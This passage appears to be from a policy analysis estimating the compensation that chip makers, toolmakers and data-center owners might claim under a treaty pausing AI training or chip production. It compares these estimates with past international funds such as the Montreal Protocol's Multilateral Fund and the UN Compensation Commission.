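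The closest South Korean case concerns the Kaesong industrial complex, just inside North Korea, where about 120 South Korean companies had factories. The South Korean government shut it down in 2016 for security reasons. In 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld the shutdown and found no constitutional right to compensation for the companies' losses. SK hynix could point out that those companies chose an unusually risky location, while its own main factories are in South Korea.

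### Cancelled contracts, expected sales, idle equipment and share prices

The table applies these rulings to four losses that companies would report in a pause. The last column assumes that the ban is fair and that the government made no specific promise to the claimant.

| Loss | If the state acted unlawfully | If the ban is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled contracts | Often paid, if the profit is well documented | Rarely paid |
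| Expected sales without a contract | Sometimes paid, after a long history of dealings | Almost never paid |
| Idle equipment | Paid at market value, minus what it still earns | Paid if the state takes it; otherwise rarely |
| Lower share prices | Used only as evidence of a company's value | Not paid |

Lost profits are easiest to prove when they come from cancelled contracts. SK hynix's long-term agreements, for example, set a range of prices, so a fund would not have to rely on the company's forecasts. If governments cancelled such agreements without paying, suppliers might hesitate to build the next factory that a government wanted. But experienced companies can agree in advance who bears the risk of a ban, and many ask for deposits for this purpose. A treaty that paid for these contracts would protect buyers and sellers from a risk they had already divided.

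Nvidia could argue that a rule limited to signed contracts doesn't reflect how it does business. The same hyperscalers have bought its chips for years, so even a cautious tribunal might find the next few quarters' sales certain enough. However, no company has a right to its customers' future orders, and estimates of lost sales become less reliable with each year of a pause. Tribunals prefer past results to forecasts, but after a boom like SK hynix's, even past results support a wide range of loss estimates.

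Fairness favors compensating the owners of idle equipment, because they bought legal machines at known prices and a few companies would bear the cost of a pause that would benefit everyone. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the Takings Clause was meant to keep the government from making some people alone bear burdens that the whole public should share.

The arguments against compensating owners are that most could still earn money from inference and that many bought their machines when a training ban was already foreseeable. An owner that bought accelerators in 2022 could argue that hardly anyone expected a ban then. That argument is weaker for machines ordered in late 2026, after AI workers had asked for tools to slow development and members of Congress had proposed a moratorium on data centers. Foreseeability would therefore weaken claims for the newest and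 most valuable equipment.

One advantage of share prices as evidence is that thousands of investors set them without trying to win a compensation case. Tribunals have used them to value companies that a state had taken over. Some international guidelines set the valuation date just before the decision to take property became public, so that the announcement does not lower the payment. But shareholders in a pause would still own their shares, and a fund that paid both them and the company would pay for the same lost profits twice. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders when the alleged wrong had been done to a Canadian company. Some investment treaties allow shareholders to claim, so a pause treaty would have to exclude such claims explicitly.

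## A worked range of claims compared with past treaty funds

For a one-year claim, the loss identity gives middle estimates of about $60 billion for a training-only pause, $160 billion for a growth cap and $270 billion for a production stop. The ranges around these estimates are very wide, but even the smallest estimate is many times what any past treaty fund has had to spend in a year. Adding up companies' published figures would give a much larger one-year claim of about $1.5 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast about $730 billion of capex for 2026, Nvidia's data-center sales are running at $430 billion a year, and SK hynix's total sales are running at $315 billion.

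### Why $1.5 trillion is too high

Hyperscalers buy Nvidia's data-center products at a rate of $240 billion a year, and that money appears both in their capex and in Nvidia's sales. Counting it only once leaves about $1.2 trillion. Roughly $230 billion of SK hynix's sales come from ordinary memory and flash storage, which a pause would affect much less than HBM. Excluding those sales reduces the sum to about $1.0 trillion.

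About half of that is the rest of the hyperscalers' capex, which doesn't count as a loss because buyers who cancel keep their money. The other $515 billion is sales of Nvidia's data-center products and SK hynix's HBM, on which the sellers lose only their margin. The sum also leaves out some companies that would lose money, such as AMD, Broadcom and the toolmakers.

### The assumptions

The estimate starts from a year's gross profit on AI chips and the tools that make them.

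| Sellers | Gross profit a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $322 billion | Data-center sales at the company-wide margin |
| Nvidia's suppliers | $54 billion | Half of what Nvidia spends on making these products |
| Other accelerator makers and their suppliers | $75 billion | A fifth of the two rows above |
| Toolmakers | $30 billion | About $10 billion for ASML, twice that for the rest |
| **Total** | **about $480 billion** | |

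Only Nvidia's row comes fairly directly from company accounts. The half, the fifth and the doubling for other toolmakers are guesses, but the rows that use them together make up only a third of the total.

The low case halves the $480 billion because a cautious claims body might well use Nvidia's last full fiscal year as the baseline, and sales that year were a little under half the present rate. The high case adds 50 percent, which is the low end of what Nvidia's growth forecast implies.

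**Sales prevented.** Suppose the world has 100 accelerators and would have 250 a year later, roughly the recent pace of growth. Ignoring worn-out machines, buyers would order 150. If research uses a quarter of all computing, customers will need only 187.5 of the 250, so a training-only pause cuts orders to 87.5, a fall of 42 percent. In general, a pause that frees a share r of computing, when the stock would have grown by a factor g, prevents this share of the year's sales:

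**Share of sales prevented = r × g / (g − 1)**

The high case uses the full 42 percent fall. The middle case uses half that, 21 percent, and assumes customers already wanted a sixth more inference than they could get. If they wanted a third more, they would use all the freed machines and the sellers would lose nothing.

The calculation for a growth cap must also include replacements for worn-out machines. If 20 of the 100 machines wear out during the year, buyers would have ordered 170 without a cap. A cap that allows the stock to double reduces orders to 120, a cut of about 30 percent. A cap that allows the stock to grow by about half cuts orders by 60 percent, one that allows only replacements cuts them by almost 90 percent, and a production stop eliminates them.

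The middle case assumes that half of the margin lost on orders comes back after the pause, and the other cases assume three quarters and one quarter. The evidence for these shares is weak. Nvidia recovered very little after the H20 ban, but a worldwide pause would leave no rivals free to take its customers. However, suppliers that are already sold out cannot make two years' worth of chips in one, so returning orders would keep them busy for some extra months, if the boom lasted that long.

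**Unsold stock.** Sellers would also lose what they had spent on chips and parts that became obsolete before they could be sold. If all sales stopped, this loss would be $30 billion in the middle case, about the size of Nvidia's inventory in July. It would be $70 billion in the high case, which scales the H20 charge up to Nvidia's present sales. Under the milder designs, which prevent fewer sales, the loss would be proportionally smaller.

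**Data-center owners.** The owners' loss depends on the rent that AI machines earn worldwide, and no total has been published. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If its share of the world's computing has risen to about a sixth, the total rent is around $300 billion a year. In the middle case for a training-only pause, owners would rent out some of the freed machines at once and the rest within about two months, as demand grew. Lower rents in the meantime would cost them about $3 billion.

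Under a production stop, owners as a group would probably gain. With no new chips, demand growing at the recent pace and a price elasticity of one, rents on existing machines would average about 23 percent higher than before, a gain of roughly $70 billion over the year. New buildings would stand empty without chips, but this loss would be much smaller than the gain in rents. Buildings and power supply account for about a third of a campus's cost, so the four companies' capex for 2026 implies about $240 billion of spending on them, and a year's delay at 10 percent would cost $24 billion. The middle case therefore sets the owners' claim at zero for both the growth cap and the production stop. It does not subtract their gains, because owners would not voluntarily pay them into the fund.

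The high case assumes inspectors are unprepared and have to shut down half of the world's machines for six months, at a cost of $75 billion in rent. The estimates assume zero resale value throughout, because owners who expect to use their machines again within a year would mostly keep them.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gross profit on AI chips and tools | $240 billion | $480 billion | $720 billion |
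| Sales prevented by a training-only pause | 0% | 21% | 42% |
| Sales prevented by a growth cap | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Sales prevented by a production stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lost margin that returns later | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Loss on unsold stock if all sales stop | $0 | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| Owners' loss after inference earnings | $0 | $3 billion or $0 | $75 billion |

### The results

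In the middle case of a growth cap, the lost margin is 60 percent of $480 billion, or $288 billion. Half of it returns, leaving $144 billion. The loss on stock is 60 percent of $30 billion, or $18 billion, so the total loss is $162 billion. The other cells are calculated the same way.

| One-year pause | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only pause | $0 | $60 billion | $331 billion |
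| Growth cap | $18 billion | $162 billion | $624 billion |
| Production stop | $60 billion | $270 billion | $685 billion |

The high column is close to a ceiling for these kinds of loss, because reaching it would require every input to be unfavorable to the fund at once. Two of the inputs offset each other, since if inspectors shut down half of all machines, customers would want more new chips and sellers would lose less.

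The table leaves out the profits AI developers hoped to make on models they never trained, the fall in ordinary memory prices, losses to builders and electricity companies, and the cost of inspections.

Courts rarely award lost profits after a lawful ban. If a fund followed them and covered only sunk costs, meaning unsold stock and the owners' loss, the middle estimates would fall to $9 billion for a training-only pause, $18 billion for a growth cap and $30 billion for a production stop. These are about a seventh to a ninth of the estimates that include lost profits.

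The next table starts from the $162 billion for a growth cap and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales prevented by the cap | 30% or 90% | $81 billion or $243 billion | $162 billion |
| Yearly gross profit in the baseline | $240 billion or $720 billion | $90 billion or $234 billion | $144 billion |
| Lost margin that returns | 75% or 25% | $90 billion or $234 billion | $144 billion |
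| Owners' loss | $0 or $75 billion | $162 billion or $237 billion | $75 billion |
| Loss on unsold stock | $0 or $70 billion | $144 billion or $186 billion | $42 billion |

The share of chip sales that the treaty prevents matters most, and it is the only one of these inputs that negotiators choose. The baseline and the returning orders matter almost as much. Negotiators could settle the baseline in advance by naming a year. They could not settle returning orders in advance, but a fund could pay part of each claim at the start and the rest once the sellers' later sales were known.

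The claim grows faster than the length of the pause, because fewer orders return after a longer one. A two-year production stop puts $960 billion of margin at risk. If a quarter of that were recovered, the claim would be $750 billion, nearly three times the claim for a one-year stop.

### What past funds received and spent

Governments have paid one another to comply with treaties before, though never on this scale. The table lists the amounts they promised separately from the amounts recipients received. The last column gives a rough multiplier, based on US consumer prices, for converting either amount into 2026 dollars.

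| Fund or program | Period | Promised | Paid out | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | 1991–2025 | $5.1 billion | $3.9 billion | 1.6 |
| Green Climate Fund | 2015–July 2026 | $29.7 billion | $6.9 billion | 1.2 |
| Loss and damage fund | 2023–July 2026 | $0.8 billion | $0 | 1.0 |
| US threat reduction | 1992–2001 | $4 billion | no comparable total | 2.1 |
| US purchase of Russian uranium | 1993–2013 | $12 billion | about $17 billion | 1.7 |
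| KEDO | 1995–2006 | $4.6 billion | about $2.5 billion | 1.9 |

**The Multilateral Fund** helps developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The totals in the table come from the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

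Adding up the Multilateral Fund's budgets overstates its size, because unspent money goes into the next budget and is counted again. The twelve three-year budgets the fund lists for 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion, over $1 billion more than countries had pledged by 2025, and this double counting explains part of the gap. The $965 million budget for 2024 to 2026, for example, included $429 million from the previous period, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*.

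**The Green Climate Fund** pays for projects that cut emissions in developing countries or help them adapt to climate change. Donors have paid almost all of the $19.2 billion they pledged in its first two funding rounds. In the current round, which covers 2024 to 2027, they had paid $5.5 billion of the $10.5 billion they pledged by July 2026, according to the fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026). That document still lists the full British pledge of $2 billion, although the United Kingdom halved it earlier in the year.

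The Green Climate Fund also pays out slowly. By July 2026 it had approved $20.4 billion for projects but disbursed only $6.9 billion. Slow payment suits dams and solar plants, which take years to build, but an AI cloud company with debts to service could go bankrupt while it waited.

**The loss and damage fund** is meant to help poorer countries recover from harm caused by climate change. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* puts pledges at $822 million and payments into the fund at $448 million. By July 2026 the fund held $474 million and had received requests for $2.8 billion, as Palmuu (2026) reports in *Loss & Damage Fund*. It had not yet paid anything to affected communities, according to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026).

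*Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) describes how developed countries at the November climate talks resisted wording that would have called on them to pay more. They had accepted the loss and damage fund only on the understanding that it did not involve liability or compensation. States that wanted payment for lost chip sales would probably meet the same objection.

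**US threat reduction**, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it, helped former Soviet states dismantle and secure their weapons. Congress had allocated about $4 billion to it by 2001, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. Yearly spending grew from $400 million in the Defense Department's budget to more than $1 billion across three departments (Congressional Research Service, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*). For fiscal year 2013, the administration asked for about $880 million, including $519 million for the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction program (Congressional Research Service).

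**The uranium purchase** is the closest precedent for a buyback of chips. Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from nuclear weapons into reactor fuel, and an American company bought the fuel and sold it to power plants. The two governments first valued the deal at about $12 billion, but common estimates are that Russia earned around $17 billion because uranium prices rose. The power plants needed fuel anyway, so the deal cost US taxpayers very little. A government that bought chips could recover its money in the same way only if the treaty let it rent them out for inference.

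**KEDO**, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, was set up to build two power reactors in North Korea, which in return froze the reactors it could use to make plutonium for weapons. KEDO also supplied 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year to replace the electricity that the frozen reactors would have produced. The new reactors were to cost about $4.6 billion, but they were only about a third built when the agreement collapsed in 2002 and 2003. South Korea, which had paid the largest share, got nothing usable for its money. Donors to a pause fund could limit that risk by paying in installments while the pause holds.

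### Comparing the sizes

The table shows the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex divided by each fund's annual funding in 2026 dollars. The last column instead uses the $162 billion middle estimate for a growth cap.

| Fund or program | Yearly money | Capex is larger by | Growth-cap claim is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, 2027–2029 budget | $0.23 billion | 3,200 times | 700 times |
| Loss and damage fund, pledges over three years | $0.27 billion | 2,700 times | 590 times |
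| KEDO | $0.43 billion | 1,700 times | 380 times |
| US threat reduction, 2013 request | $1.25 billion | 580 times | 130 times |
| Russian uranium | $1.5 billion | 500 times | 110 times |
| Green Climate Fund, 2024–2027 pledges | $2.6 billion | 280 times | 60 times |

The ratio for the Multilateral Fund depends heavily on which years and which money are included. It was about 2,300 under the 2024–2026 budget and rose because governments cut the budget. It is about 6,100 if only new contributions are counted.

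A more basic flaw in all the capex ratios is that they compare what an industry spends with what a fund pays. The ozone treaty would also look unaffordable if its fund were compared with everything the world spent on refrigerators and air conditioners. The last column is fairer because it compares payments with payments, but it still compares a claim for lost profit with funds that mostly paid for other things.

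### The incremental-cost rule

Under Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol, the Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to give up its old coolant. New equipment costs $1 million, the new coolant adds $400,000 to its costs over the period the fund covers, and more efficient machines save $150,000. The fund pays $1.25 million. It does not count the factory's sales and profits, because the factory goes on selling refrigerators.

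A strict version of this rule would make a pause cheap. The largest owners of computing equipment will have roughly $600 billion of it at the end of 2026. If inspectors, record-keeping and devices that restrict chips to inference cost 1 percent of that amount, the bill would be about $6 billion.

The refrigerator factory, however, had a substitute to sell. A chip maker under a production stop has no substitute for its accelerators, so there is no conversion to pay for. The treaty's list of incremental costs still covers such a case, because it includes "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of plants that are not replaced. In 2013 the fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its production of one group of coolants, which included closing factories. South Korea or Taiwan could cite that payment when seeking compensation for idle memory and packaging lines.

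Several of the fund's other rules would help limit such claims. The fund does not pay to convert factories built after certain cut-off dates, which removes the incentive to build a plant to be paid for closing it. It also reduces payments when foreigners own part of the factory. This last rule would be hard to apply to a pause and might exclude a large part of every claim, because many of the same investment funds hold shares in Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

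The most important difference is who receives the money. The Multilateral Fund pays only developing countries, while richer countries bear their own costs and contribute to the fund. Under that arrangement, the United States and the Netherlands would pay into a pause fund, and Nvidia and ASML would get nothing. Nvidia accounts for two thirds of the gross profit in the estimate. A fund that did pay American companies would therefore mostly move money from American taxpayers to American shareholders, which the United States could do without a treaty.

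### Shares of industry sales

The ozone treaty regulated a small industry. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, the main chemicals the treaty banned, sold about $600 million of them a year in the late 1980s, roughly a quarter of the market. World sales were therefore about $2.4 billion a year, or $7 billion in 2026 dollars. From 1994 to 1996, the Multilateral Fund's budget was $170 million a year, or about $370 million in 2026 dollars, which is 5 percent of those sales. The same share of Nvidia's data-center sales would be $23 billion a year.

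That comparison still understates how large the fund was relative to the market of the countries it covered. Developing countries used perhaps 15 percent of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, so the fund's budget equaled about a third of their share of the market. A third of Nvidia's data-center sales is roughly $150 billion, close to the middle estimate for a growth cap. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests the claims are less outlandish than a ratio of 700 makes them look.

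The Green Climate Fund's yearly pledges equal 0.1 percent of the value of the oil the world uses, which is about 100 million barrels a day, or about $2.6 trillion a year at $70 a barrel. None of the money compensates oil producers for sales lost to climate treaties. Saudi Arabia and other exporters have asked for such compensation in climate talks since the 1990s but have never received it.

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of the expected revenue. It had collected about $13 million when it gave up in 2013. Ecuador was a poor country asking for money to protect a rainforest, so richer states seeking compensation for Nvidia or SK hynix would probably find donors even harder to persuade. But those states would have more bargaining power, because a training pause could not work without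 them.

In the uranium deal, by contrast, Russia received roughly the full market price, because the buyer got something it could use. The other programs have no regulated industry to compare with. The loss and damage fund responds to disasters, and threat reduction dealt with weapons that no one was selling. The two reactors KEDO promised would have had about eight times the capacity of the three that North Korea stopped running or building. The donors were paying for security, and the price depended more on North Korea's bargaining power than on its costs.

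### The largest compensation program

The United Nations Compensation Commission shows how much an international body can pay when governments accept claims for lost sales. The Security Council created it in 1991 to compensate people, companies and states for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Gaffey (2022), in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, reports that claimants asked for $352 billion and received $52.4 billion, about 15 percent. Adjusted for inflation since the invasion, the claims were about $870 billion and the awards about $130 billion. The amount claimed is larger than the high estimate for a production stop, and the amount awarded falls between the middle estimates for a training-only pause and a growth cap.

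| Claims | Amount sought | Amount awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $352 billion | $52.4 billion | 15% |
| Companies | $79 billion | $26.3 billion | 33% |
| Environmental damage | $85 billion | $5.3 billion | 6% |

The companies' figures come from the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Category E*. More than half of their award, $14.7 billion, went to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation for oil it could not produce or sell because its fields were damaged. Other companies received about a fifth of what they claimed. The Kuwait Petroleum award is the best precedent for paying lost sales. The claim was provable because Kuwait had known reserves and a production record, and because oil has a public price, whereas accelerators have no comparable price record.

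Applying the 15 percent to the naive $1.5 trillion gives about $220 billion, and the companies' 33 percent gives about $490 billion. Applying either rate to the estimates above would be wrong, because the loss identity has already removed double counting and avoidable costs. The rates also depend on how much claimants exaggerated in that case. Still, they are a useful check, since a skeptical review of inflated claims and a calculation from margins give amounts of the same order of magnitude.

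The commission is an upper benchmark because its legal basis was far stronger than that of a pause fund. Iraq had started an illegal war and accepted that it was liable, so the panels had to decide only whether each loss was direct, real and correctly valued. Nobody would be at fault in a pause that governments agreed to. A pause fund could still copy some of the commission's procedure. The commission handled 2.7 million claims and paid fixed sums for the simplest, such as $2,500 to a person who had fled. It cost $426 million to run over three decades, less than 1 percent of what it awarded. A fixed payment per cancelled accelerator would be similarly quick to administer.

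It also had a source of money that did not depend on donors. Iraq at first had to hand over up to 30 percent of its oil export revenue, which the Security Council later cut to 25 percent and then to 5 percent. A pause fund might similarly draw on the $70 billion that owners of existing accelerators could gain from a production stop. A levy of half that gain would cover the $30 billion of unsold stock in the middle estimate, but only about an eighth of the full claim.

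The commission drew on Iraq's oil revenue but still took until January 2022 to pay the last claim, and it paid no interest. U.S. prices had roughly doubled since the invasion by then, so the final payment of $629 million bought less than half of what it would have in 1991.
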